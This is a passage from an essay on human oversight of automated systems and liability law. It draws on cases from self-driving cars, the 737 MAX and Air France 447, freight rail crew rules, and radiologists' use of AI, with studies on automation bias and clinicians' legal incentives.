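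In April 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began to examine whether the recall had worked, because updated cars were still crashing. It noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. A separate federal investigation into Full Self-Driving covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal 'Full Self-Driving' pedestrian crash*.

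California regulators also forced Tesla to stop using the Autopilot name in its marketing there by threatening to suspend its sales licence for 30 days, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Avoids California Sales Halt Over Autopilot Marketing* (2026). A less misleading name could help correct the overtrust that Obidzinski and Oytana model.

At least one change after the verdict relaxed Tesla's demands on drivers' attention. In December 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the latest version of Full Self-Driving would let drivers text in some traffic conditions. Texting while driving was illegal in nearly every state, so the driver would remain responsible while the car did less to keep her attentive. Musk's statement is hard to reconcile with the idea that the $243 million verdict had made Tesla much stricter about attention, though one statement does not show that liability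 has failed, especially while the appeal is undecided.

### Laws that decide who is driving

In the Florida case, a jury had to divide responsibility six years after the crash. Legislators can instead decide in advance who is responsible while a car drives itself, as Britain did in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024.

The Act lets the government authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention". A manufacturer therefore cannot make up for an unsafe system by telling the driver to watch. The government must also set safety principles that aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers, which is higher than the standard of the average driver.

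Some authorised cars will have a "user-in-charge", a person in the driving seat who can take over when the car signals her to. While the car is driving itself, she cannot be prosecuted for how it drives. If it runs a red light while she is reading, she commits no offence. She must still be fit to drive, and she remains responsible for matters such as insurance and the car's condition.

The immunity ends if the car signals her to take over and the time allowed for the handover runs out. This is the riskiest part of the arrangement, because someone who has been reading for an hour may take over badly. The Act therefore requires the car to give her enough time and to handle the situation safely if she does not respond, so a car that handed over control a second before a crash would not comply.

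Responsibility for the driving passes to an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer. Regulators can fine it, order it to fix problems, or suspend its authorisation. A company that hides safety information from regulators commits a crime, and its senior managers can be guilty too. Cruise's false report shows why this rule is useful when a company is responsible for its own cars' mistakes.

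An earlier law, from 2018, covers compensation for victims. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. The victim does not have to prove that the software was defective. An insurer that handles many similar crashes is also much better placed to find a defect than a single victim like Dillon Angulo.

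California has taken a smaller step. Since July 2026, its police have been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Before then, they had no one to ticket because the car had no driver.

There is no evidence yet on whether the British law reduces crashes. The government planned to bring it fully into force in the second half of 2027. The immunity will not cover people who use partially automated cars, so a British driver in McGee's position would still be responsible for watching the road. For those cars, the Act mainly restricts marketing, by making it an offence to mislead people into thinking a car can drive itself when it is not authorised to.

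## Aviation and rail: trained crews and required second operators

A driver who supervises her car usually has no special training and nobody beside her to notice when she stops watching. Airline pilots have special training and a second pilot beside them, and their passengers are very safe. MIT researchers Barnett and Reig Torra (2024) put the risk of death between 2018 and 2022 at one per 13.7 million passenger boardings. Much of this safety comes from better engines, air traffic control and the automation itself, so the figure doesn't measure how well pilots oversee machines.

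### What pilots catch

*Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), submitted to the US aviation regulator, the FAA, looks at that question more closely. The working group's members came from regulators, airlines, manufacturers, pilots' unions and universities. They compared reports of accidents and major incidents with records made by observers who rode in the cockpit on ordinary flights.

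Crews had to deal with an equipment malfunction on 20 percent of ordinary flights. Malfunctions also featured in more than half of the major incidents, in which pilots kept the danger from becoming a disaster, but in only 15 percent of accidents. The figure for accidents is surely lower than the one for ordinary flights because the observers noted any fault that the crew had to handle, while accident investigators listed only those that contributed to a crash. Comparing the two figures directly would imply that a flight with a malfunction is about 30 percent less likely to crash than one without. Still, pilots evidently handle most malfunctions as a matter of routine.

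The group could not calculate a catch rate, because hardly anyone records the problems that pilots prevent. It could say more about their failures.

| Problem | Share of accidents reviewed |
|---|---|
| Error in flying by hand | Over 60% |
| Pilots "out of the control loop" and unprepared to take over | Over 50% |
| Wrong autopilot mode selected | 27% |
| Overconfidence in the automation | About 25% |

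Pilots also hesitate to abandon a landing. If a plane comes in too fast or too high, the crew is normally supposed to climb away and try again. On ordinary flights, crews did so in only 3 percent of such approaches. Most of the others ended in a normal landing, but 10 percent ended in a safe landing that broke some limit, such as touching down too far along the runway. People may also perform an override badly if they seldom use it. When crews did climb away, they exceeded a limit 98 percent of the time, for example by flying too fast for the position of the flaps.

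Experiments support the worry about practice. In *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), 126 airline pilots flew an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, did worse than short-haul pilots. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 pilots and found that their handling of the controls was still fairly good. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. This loss is more worrying for an overseer, who has to notice a problem before she can correct it by hand.

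### What supports them, and what it costs

Airlines and governments do a great deal to keep pilots capable of taking over. American airline pilots generally need 1,500 hours of flying to qualify, and they have regular medical examinations. They return to the simulator every year, or typically every six months for captains, to practise handling failures they may never meet in the air.

This training works best for the failures crews rehearse. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 pilots on familiar emergencies, such as a stall. The pilots responded promptly and correctly when the emergency came as it does in training, but many were slow or chose the wrong response when it came unexpectedly.

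Pilots also check each other. One flies while the other monitors, and they confirm important settings aloud. Limits on working hours are meant to keep both alert. When the FAA tightened these limits for passenger airlines in 2011, it estimated the cost to the industry at $297 million and the benefits at $247 million to $470 million. It exempted cargo airlines because the cost there would have exceeded the benefits of having rested pilots, which depend on how many lives are at stake.

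A pilot who makes a mistake has good reason to report it. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the FAA, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. After an accident, independent investigators look for causes beyond the actions of the last person at the controls. In the United States, NTSB accident reports cannot be used as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for airlines and manufacturers to cooperate.

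No study separates the effects of these conditions, so it isn't clear which of them an overseer could do without. But they all cost money, so manufacturers and airlines have a reason to economise on them.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing designed the 737 MAX so that pilots of earlier 737s could fly it without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required such training. When Lion Air, an Indonesian airline, asked about simulator sessions in 2017, Boeing employees talked it out of them.

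The plane had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS acted when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

The pilots were supposed to save the plane if the sensor failed. Boeing assumed that they would respond to the unwanted movement within four seconds and could use an existing procedure to cut power to the stabiliser's motor. According to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic.

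The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the nose-down movement without simulating the sensor failure that would cause it. On the real flights, that failure also triggered a false stall warning, which shook the control column, and set off alerts about airspeed and altitude. The crews had to find the fault amid several misleading signs, and the Lion Air crews did not know that MCAS existed.

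A faulty sensor set off MCAS on three known flights. On the first, a Lion Air flight in October 2018, an off-duty pilot was in the cockpit, and Bloomberg reported that he diagnosed the problem. The crew cut power to the motor that MCAS was using to push the nose down and landed safely, but they left important details out of the maintenance log. The next day a different crew flew the same plane. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who could not hold the nose up, and all 189 people on board died.

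In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew cut the power, as Boeing had advised after the first crash. By then the plane was flying so fast that they could not turn the stabiliser by hand. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again and the plane crashed, killing 157 people.

Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said the following month that the pilots had not "completely" followed the procedures. Sam Graves, a senior Republican on the House committee, said that pilots trained in the United States would have coped. The criticism had some basis, because the Ethiopian crew had left the engines at take-off power. The American and French investigation agencies later complained that Ethiopia's investigators had paid too little attention to the crew's performance in their final report. But any system that needs a crew to respond so quickly and accurately should also allow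 for crews that don't.

The legal blame soon shifted from the pilots to Boeing. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Of this, $1.77 billion went to airlines, $500 million to victims' families and $244 million to the government as a penalty. That November, Boeing accepted liability for compensating the families of those killed in the Ethiopian crash and agreed not to blame the pilots. In return, the families gave up punitive damages. Prosecutors charged only one individual, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the MAX, who was acquitted in 2022.

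The criminal case against Boeing continued after prosecutors accused the company of breaking the 2021 agreement. A federal judge dismissed the charge in November 2025, at the government's request, after Boeing agreed to a new settlement worth $1.1 billion. That month, the first civil jury to hear a case from the Ethiopian crash awarded one victim's family more than $28 million.

Boeing therefore ended up paying for the harm, as well as for a worldwide grounding that lasted 20 months in the United States. The liability models allow for users who overrate the AI, but here the firm overrated the overseers. Suppose it expects crews to stop 99 of every 100 faulty activations. In fact they stopped one of three. On those figures the firm would underestimate the harm by a factor of about 67, and even full liability would give it far too little reason to use a second sensor. (Three flights are too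 few to measure a catch rate, but enough to rule out anything close to 99 percent.)

Boeing has since changed MCAS to compare both sensors, to act only once each time the nose gets too high, and never to overpower a pilot pulling on the control column. Regulators also required the simulator training that Boeing had tried to avoid. The main fix was making the system itself safer, and better training for the pilots overseeing it added a second layer of protection.

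### Air France 447

The crash of Air France 447 on 1 June 2009 began with a small fault. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The account below follows the final report by the BEA, France's accident investigation agency.

The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes earlier, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. Ice crystals then blocked the pitot tubes, which measure airspeed. The computers received inconsistent readings, so the autopilot switched itself off. If the pilots had kept the plane's angle and engine power steady, it would probably have flown on safely until the readings returned less than a minute later.

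The pilot flying pulled the nose up instead. The plane climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000 feet and lost speed until it stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot switched off and did not identify the stall either.

By then the warning had become misleading. The measured airspeed had fallen so low that the computers treated the sensor data as invalid and stopped the warning. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the data became valid and the warning came back. The plane hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot switched off.

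Two trained pilots were in the cockpit at the start and three by the end. Cross-checking failed partly because an A330's two control sticks are not linked, so the second pilot could not feel that his colleague was pulling back. Both pilots also saw the same confusing displays, and neither had practised flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed.

A second overseer adds less when the same thing misleads both. Suppose each of two pilots misses 10 percent of problems. If their misses are independent, they both miss the same problem 1 percent of the time. If half of each pilot's misses come from a display that misleads them both, that rises to about 5.3 percent.

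The criminal case took 17 years. Investigating judges dismissed it in 2019, an appeal court revived it, and prosecutors recommended acquittal at the trial in 2022. The trial court cleared both companies in April 2023. It found errors of "imprudence" but "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

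On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal reversed this and convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. It held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* reports that the court called the crash a "foretold catastrophe" because the companies could have acted sooner on the known risks of iced-up pitot tubes and inadequate pilot training.

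Airbus announced in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that it would appeal to the Court of Cassation, which reviews questions of law. Air France also said it would appeal, according to Štandard's *Air France and Airbus Found Guilty over Fatal 2009 Rio Crash* (2026).

If the conviction stands, it will be a strong example of a court holding the organisations that equipped and trained the overseers responsible, rather than the overseers themselves. "Solely" is hard to reconcile with the BEA's account, in which the pilot's own inputs stalled the plane, although legal responsibility differs from physical cause. Each company received the maximum fine of €225,000, which is less than €1,000 per death, so any real deterrent has to come from compensation and reputational damage.

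### One pilot in cruise

Under EU rules, an airline must have two pilots on any jet and on any plane with more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise on long flights, for two to two and a half hours at a time, while the other sleeps. EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as having both pilots at the controls. Its researchers therefore had to work out what the second pilot contributes.

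Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) conclude in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that no available system can fully replace a second pilot, who notices when a colleague is unwell or falling asleep and checks that colleague's decisions. In an old experiment with simulated illness, the other pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice subtle signs. In one of the new simulator tests, a lone pilot dealing with a medical emergency chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected this only after the second pilot came back.

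The third is being awake. Grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes, so a pilot who has just woken may be of little help to her colleague in an emergency. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, she has 15 to 30 seconds to put on an oxygen mask.

Flying alone also made it harder to stay alert. In one of the experiments, 80 percent of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Yet crews handled an engine fire as well after a solo period as after normal flying. This is only mildly reassuring, because few crews took part and the second pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started.

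Rutten and colleagues concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". This does not show that solo flying would cause more accidents. The problem was partly missing evidence, because manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they planned to use. EASA put the burden of proof on those who wanted to remove the overseer. Green complains that nobody had to prove the overseer worked before AI mandates required one.

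EASA now wants new cockpit technology proven on ordinary two-pilot flights before anyone uses it to justify a smaller crew. *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that the agency has also moved its decision back from 2027. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, opposes smaller crews on safety grounds, though its members also have jobs to protect. The change is meant to save money by putting fewer pilots on long flights, but Rutten and colleagues expect no economic benefit unless regulators also relax the limits on flying hours.

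Accident figures on pilot illness provide some evidence of the value of a second pilot. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites American data from 1980 to 1989. Pilots became incapacitated on 51 scheduled airline flights, and the other pilot landed safely every time. On charter and other on-demand flights, there were 32 such cases and 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot.

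The comparison exaggerates the difference, because investigators may never hear of a lone pilot who faints briefly and recovers, and because charter planes are smaller and less automated than airliners. But 51 safe landings out of 51 is strong evidence that a second pilot can take over from a sick one.

It may also be enough to justify her cost. US airlines flew roughly 80 million hours in that decade, so at $200 an hour in today's money, a second pilot would have cost $16 billion. If each plane carried 150 people and preventing a death is worth $13 million, close to the figure the US government uses, the loss would have been about $99 billion had all 51 flights crashed. The second pilot was worth having if about one in six of those flights would otherwise have crashed, even if she never caught a mistake. Automatic landing would weaken this argument, since a plane that can land itself has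 less need of a healthy pilot.

### Two people on a freight train

Most American freight trains have an engineer, who drives, and a conductor. The conductor watches for signals and speed limits, works the track switches, and walks along the train when something breaks. In April 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) issued a rule requiring at least two crew members on most trains. It made exceptions for some small railroads and for existing one-person operations that meet safety conditions.

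The FRA first proposed a crew-size rule in 2016, when it admitted that it had no reliable or conclusive statistics on whether one-person crews were more dangerous. It withdrew the proposal in 2019, partly for that reason, and declared that states could not impose their own. A federal appeals court threw out that decision in 2021, in part because the agency had not let the public comment on it.

The statistics had not improved much by 2024. The FRA relied on studies of the mental work that conductors and engineers share, on individual accidents, and on its judgement about what a lone engineer could handle. It also received more than 13,000 public comments, most in favour of the rule.

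The agency discussed the 2013 disaster at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, where an oil train with a one-person crew ran away after its engineer had parked it for the night. The resulting fire killed 47 people. A second crew member might have noticed that the engineer had set too few handbrakes, but Canadian investigators could not conclude that having one would have prevented the accident. The agency had a better example in a collision later that year at Casselton, North Dakota, where crew members helped move oil cars away from the fire.

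Other accidents show how little a second person can add. In 2012 two Union Pacific trains collided near Goodwell, Oklahoma, killing three crew members. The engineer of one train could not see well enough to read the signals. The conductor beside him was there to catch such failures, but the NTSB found that the conductor had disengaged from his duties. The train that derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023 had three people on board, but they could not see from the cab the overheated wheel bearing that caused the derailment.

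The industry's main objection was the lack of data. The Association of American Railroads pointed out that European railways routinely run trains with one driver, and a study it commissioned found no sign that this was less safe. But European freight trains are much shorter, so a lone driver there has less to inspect when something goes wrong. The railroads also argued that much of the conductor's checking is already done by positive train control, which automatically stops a train before it can pass a red signal or take a curve too fast. By the end of 2020, the system covered all the main lines where the law requires it. It would probably have prevented the Goodwell collision.

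That argument is persuasive for driving errors, since boredom doesn't affect a machine. It is weaker once the train has stopped, when someone may have to walk two miles of track in the dark while someone else stays with the engine. The railroads' answer was to put conductors in trucks, each covering several trains. This might be cheaper, and nearly as good if the truck could arrive quickly enough.

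The rule took effect in June 2024. Railroads and their trade associations challenged it in the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, arguing that the FRA had again failed to show that a second person makes trains safer.

Accident statistics don't settle whether a second crew member makes trains safer. Nearly all American freight trains already had two people on board, mostly because of union contracts, so there were few one-person trains to compare them with. The rule makes that comparison harder by requiring two-person crews. Railroads that keep one-person trains must report on their safety every year, but these are mostly small companies running short, slow trains, so their records may be of little use in judging how safe a lone engineer would be on a main line.

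## Medicine: doctors who read with AI

Medicine has better evidence than the railways on what a second person adds, including a Swedish trial that removed the second radiologist from most breast scans.

In the usual workflow, software scores an image or marks suspicious spots on it, and a doctor decides what to report. The doctor is usually responsible for that decision under malpractice law, and the test is whether she departed from customary care. Sánchez (2026) explains in *Augmentation or erosion?* that AI makes this test hard to apply, because using AI is not yet customary and failing to use it is not yet negligent. A doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis if she follows a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring a correct one. According to an opinion article that Sánchez cites, the body that handles negligence claims against England's health service has received its first claims that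 identify AI as a possible factor.

### How radiologists weigh an AI's prediction

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients. The radiologists saw some X-rays alone, some with an AI's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The AI used only the X-ray. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers scored the radiologists' answers against the average judgement of five chest specialists.

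The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Yet seeing its predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, and slowed them by about 4 percent. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure. Seeing the clinical history did improve accuracy, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked.

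The radiologists combined their own judgment with the AI's badly, partly because they gave the AI too little weight. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI then gives a result that is ten times as likely in a patient with the disease as in one without it. If that result were independent of what she had already seen, she should multiply her odds by ten, which gives a chance of 71 percent. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, she would reach only 35 percent.

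The AI's prediction is not really independent of the radiologist's own judgment, because both are based on the same X-ray. Suppose 10 percent of patients have the condition, and she has noticed a faint shadow and put this patient's chance at 50 percent. If the AI puts it at 30 percent, that may be a reason for her to worry less, even though 30 percent is above the average for all patients. When the AI's prediction was between 20 and 60 percent, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, although they should have lowered them.

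Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case, valuing a radiologist's time at $10 per patient. For cloudy patches in the lungs, a common finding, the AI should decide almost every case alone if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a miss is costly enough, a radiologist should be involved in 51 percent of cases, but mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Radiologists who perfectly combined the prediction with their own information would be worth involving far more often, and should always see it.

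A mandate for doctors to approve every AI output therefore requires the arrangement that was seldom best in this experiment. The experiment used an academic AI model from 2019, and no patient's care depended on the answers. But its radiologists were about as accurate as those who originally read the same X-rays in hospital, and the results were similar when participants could earn a $120 bonus for accuracy.

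### When the AI is wrong

An overseer is most valuable when the AI is wrong, and several experiments have tested how doctors perform in that situation. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from a new AI system. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez reports that the least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. Real systems are wrong much less often, and a wrong rating in the experiment had no consequences.

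Experience also helped in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated 23 percent of scans as normal, compared with 63 percent without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63 percent as normal either way.

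Readers may also overlook what the AI overlooks. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers found 71 percent of certain cancers by themselves but only 39 percent when they used an AI that had missed them. These are the cancers a human reviewer is supposed to catch. But the study was small and included an unusually large share of AI errors.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked 40 clinicians to look for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 percent, cutting errors from about 13 to fewer than 4 per 100 scans. Bauer, discussing Article 14, notes that automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with AI, or fewer than 2 per 100 scans. The clinicians would have made even fewer errors if they had resisted the AI's bad advice.

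Training may not solve the problem. Sánchez reports a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given chatbot advice with serious errors in half the cases reasoned less accurately than those given the chatbot's normal advice. Since everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped. In a separate experiment, wrong advice did about as much damage when physicians thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI. A second reviewer who first hears a colleague's opinion may therefore add little, which is a good reason for Article 14 to require separate verification of biometric matches.

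### Breast screening with one radiologist instead of two

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. The work is repetitive because well over 99 percent of the women have no cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard double reading or to reading with AI.

The AI gave each scan a risk score. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes how one radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The AI also highlighted suspicious areas for them. This cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent.

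*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results, including interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next screening. The table combines its figures with the counts in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

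| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12 percent lower with AI, but this could easily be chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35 percent fall to an 18 percent rise. The trial was designed to show that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20 percent, and it narrowly succeeded.

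Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the two years after screening. Some of the other 65 might have appeared later, and some might never have caused harm. An expert position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, gives an optimistic assessment because most of the additional cancers were small but invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

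MASAI removed the second reader from lower-risk scans but kept at least one radiologist on every scan. It therefore supports reducing human review when the AI rates the risk as low, but it can't show whether the remaining radiologist is necessary. The radiologists in the trial were also moderately to highly experienced.

Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, kept both radiologists and added the AI as a third reader whose results they could not see. If the AI's score was high enough, the scan went to a consensus meeting even when both radiologists had cleared it. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, this worked better than conventional reading. Hiding the AI's results also keeps them from influencing the radiologists' first opinions. But MASAI's readers saw the AI's marks and did well too, so hiding them is not always necessary.

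AI has also helped doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, during colonoscopy. In one trial of 685 patients, Sánchez reports, it raised the share of patients with at least one adenoma detected from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. AI helped less with open-ended diagnosis. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on written cases and those without it scored 74 percent, although GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

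Sánchez suggests that a doctor can quickly check a marked spot on an image, while checking a full diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the results. If it is right, a mandate for human approval is most useful where the AI points to evidence that the reviewer can inspect for herself. (GPT-4 is far weaker than current models, so the result says little about how much better they might be alone.)

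### Whether doctors lose the skill to check

A doctor who relies on AI may become worse at working without it, and so less able to notice when it is wrong. The best-known evidence comes from Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish colonoscopy centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

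Chance alone probably does not explain a fall that large, but a change in the patients or the time of year might. The fall was bigger at centres that had started with higher detection rates, according to The Hospitalist. That could mean that doctors there had more skill to lose, or that unusually high rates were returning to normal.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

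| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only significant change was the inexperienced doctors' improvement while they had the AI. Their rate was also higher in the last phase than in the first, but the difference almost disappears after accounting for which doctors did the colonoscopies, because the three with the lowest starting rates did very few in the last phase.

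The two studies may both be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors still used it for some patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. This offers little reassurance about oversight mandates, because an overseer uses the AI every day, like the Polish doctors. There is also some evidence that doctors can learn from AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but they studied only six doctors.

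### What jurors think of doctors who overrule AI

Fear of a lawsuit could affect whether a doctor uses her own judgement. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice.

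When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not provide similar protection. A doctor who wanted only to avoid liability would therefore have good reason to accept advice to give standard care, but no strong reason to reject advice to give unusual care.

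In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults to imagine being jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. The table shows how many sided with the patient.

| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| There was no AI | 56% | 65% |
| It missed the problem too | 50% | 64% |
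| It found the problem | 73% | 79% |
| It found the problem, but jurors knew how often its alarms were false | 49% | 73% |

Jurors were much harsher on a radiologist who had dismissed a correct AI warning, but the radiologist was not clearly protected when the AI had made the same mistake. Jurors who knew about the AI's false alarms were much more lenient in the brain case, while the smaller difference in the cancer case could be chance. A hospital that records its AI's false-alarm rate may therefore help its doctors in court and make them less afraid to overrule the AI.

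Real juries hear from experts and deliberate together, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury. But doctors may change their behaviour because of what they expect a jury to think.

### When overruling costs more than accepting

Suppose a doctor faces a penalty A if she accepts a wrong AI output and R if she overrules a correct one. If she thinks the AI has a probability r of being wrong, accepting costs her rA on average and overruling costs her (1 − r)R. She will overrule it only if

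r > R / (A + R)

If the penalty for wrongly overruling the AI is three times the penalty for wrongly accepting its answer, a doctor who wants to minimize her expected penalty must be more than 75 percent sure that the AI is wrong before she overrules it.

Suppose the AI makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. After a careful look, she considers 30 clearly wrong, 80 doubtful and the other 890 fine. Of the 30, 27 are actually wrong, as are 48 of the 80 and 25 of the 890. In the table, accepting a wrong recommendation costs her €1,000, and the last column shows how much a careful look reduces her expected penalties.

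| Penalty for overruling a correct AI | How sure she must be | Errors caught | Wrongful overrides | Saving per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €200 | 17% | 75 | 35 | €68 |
| €1,000 | 50% | 75 | 35 | €40 |
| €3,000 | 75% | 27 | 3 | €18 |
| €10,000 | 91% | 0 | 0 | €0 |

With a penalty of €3,000 for overruling, she accepts all the doubtful recommendations, although 60 percent of them are wrong. If a careful look takes €25 of her time, it is worth doing when the penalties are equal but not when the penalty for overruling is €3,000, so she will approve everything unread and catch no errors. With a penalty of €10,000, she would approve even the recommendations that look clearly wrong, so looking would be pointless however little time it took.

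At the first section's costs of €5,000 for a missed error and €1,000 for a wrongful override, the harm to patients is €160,000 if she overrules both the clearly wrong and the doubtful cases, and €500,000 if she accepts everything. Doubling both penalties in the third row would give her a reason to look again, but she would still accept the doubtful cases.

Doctors' actual penalties also depend on whether the mistake is a missed disease or a false alarm. The typical radiologist in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment treated a false alarm as half as bad as a miss, and so would recommend follow-up when the chance of disease was above 33 percent. Suppose the penalty for a miss is proportional to the share of jurors who sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case. She would then recommend follow-up above 28 percent if the AI had flagged the scan and above 36 percent if it had cleared it. When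 the chance of disease was between those figures, she would do whatever the AI recommended, and otherwise she would follow her own judgement.

On these rough numbers, jurors' attitudes alone would not lead many radiologists to defer to the AI. Hospitals could have a larger effect, for example by questioning doctors about every override but never about an approval. The opinion article that Sánchez cites recommends that doctors be able to justify accepting an AI's advice as well as rejecting it, and record their reasons, which would at least make the paperwork the same for both.

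### Who pays under the contract

A doctor's insurer or employer usually pays any malpractice damages. But a claim still takes up the doctor's time and can harm her reputation, and in the United States a payment on her behalf is recorded in a national database that hospitals check before hiring. Contracts between hospitals and software companies help determine who bears the rest of the cost.

Koppel and Kreda (2009) described how sellers of medical record software used "hold harmless" clauses to pass liability to hospitals and clinicians, even when the clinicians had followed the sellers' instructions. The sellers argued that trained professionals should notice the software's mistakes. An AI firm whose product requires a doctor's approval could make the same argument. Leaving all the liability with the doctor can be efficient, as in Chopard and Musy's model, but a doctor who sees one patient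 at a time can't easily judge a system's overall accuracy.

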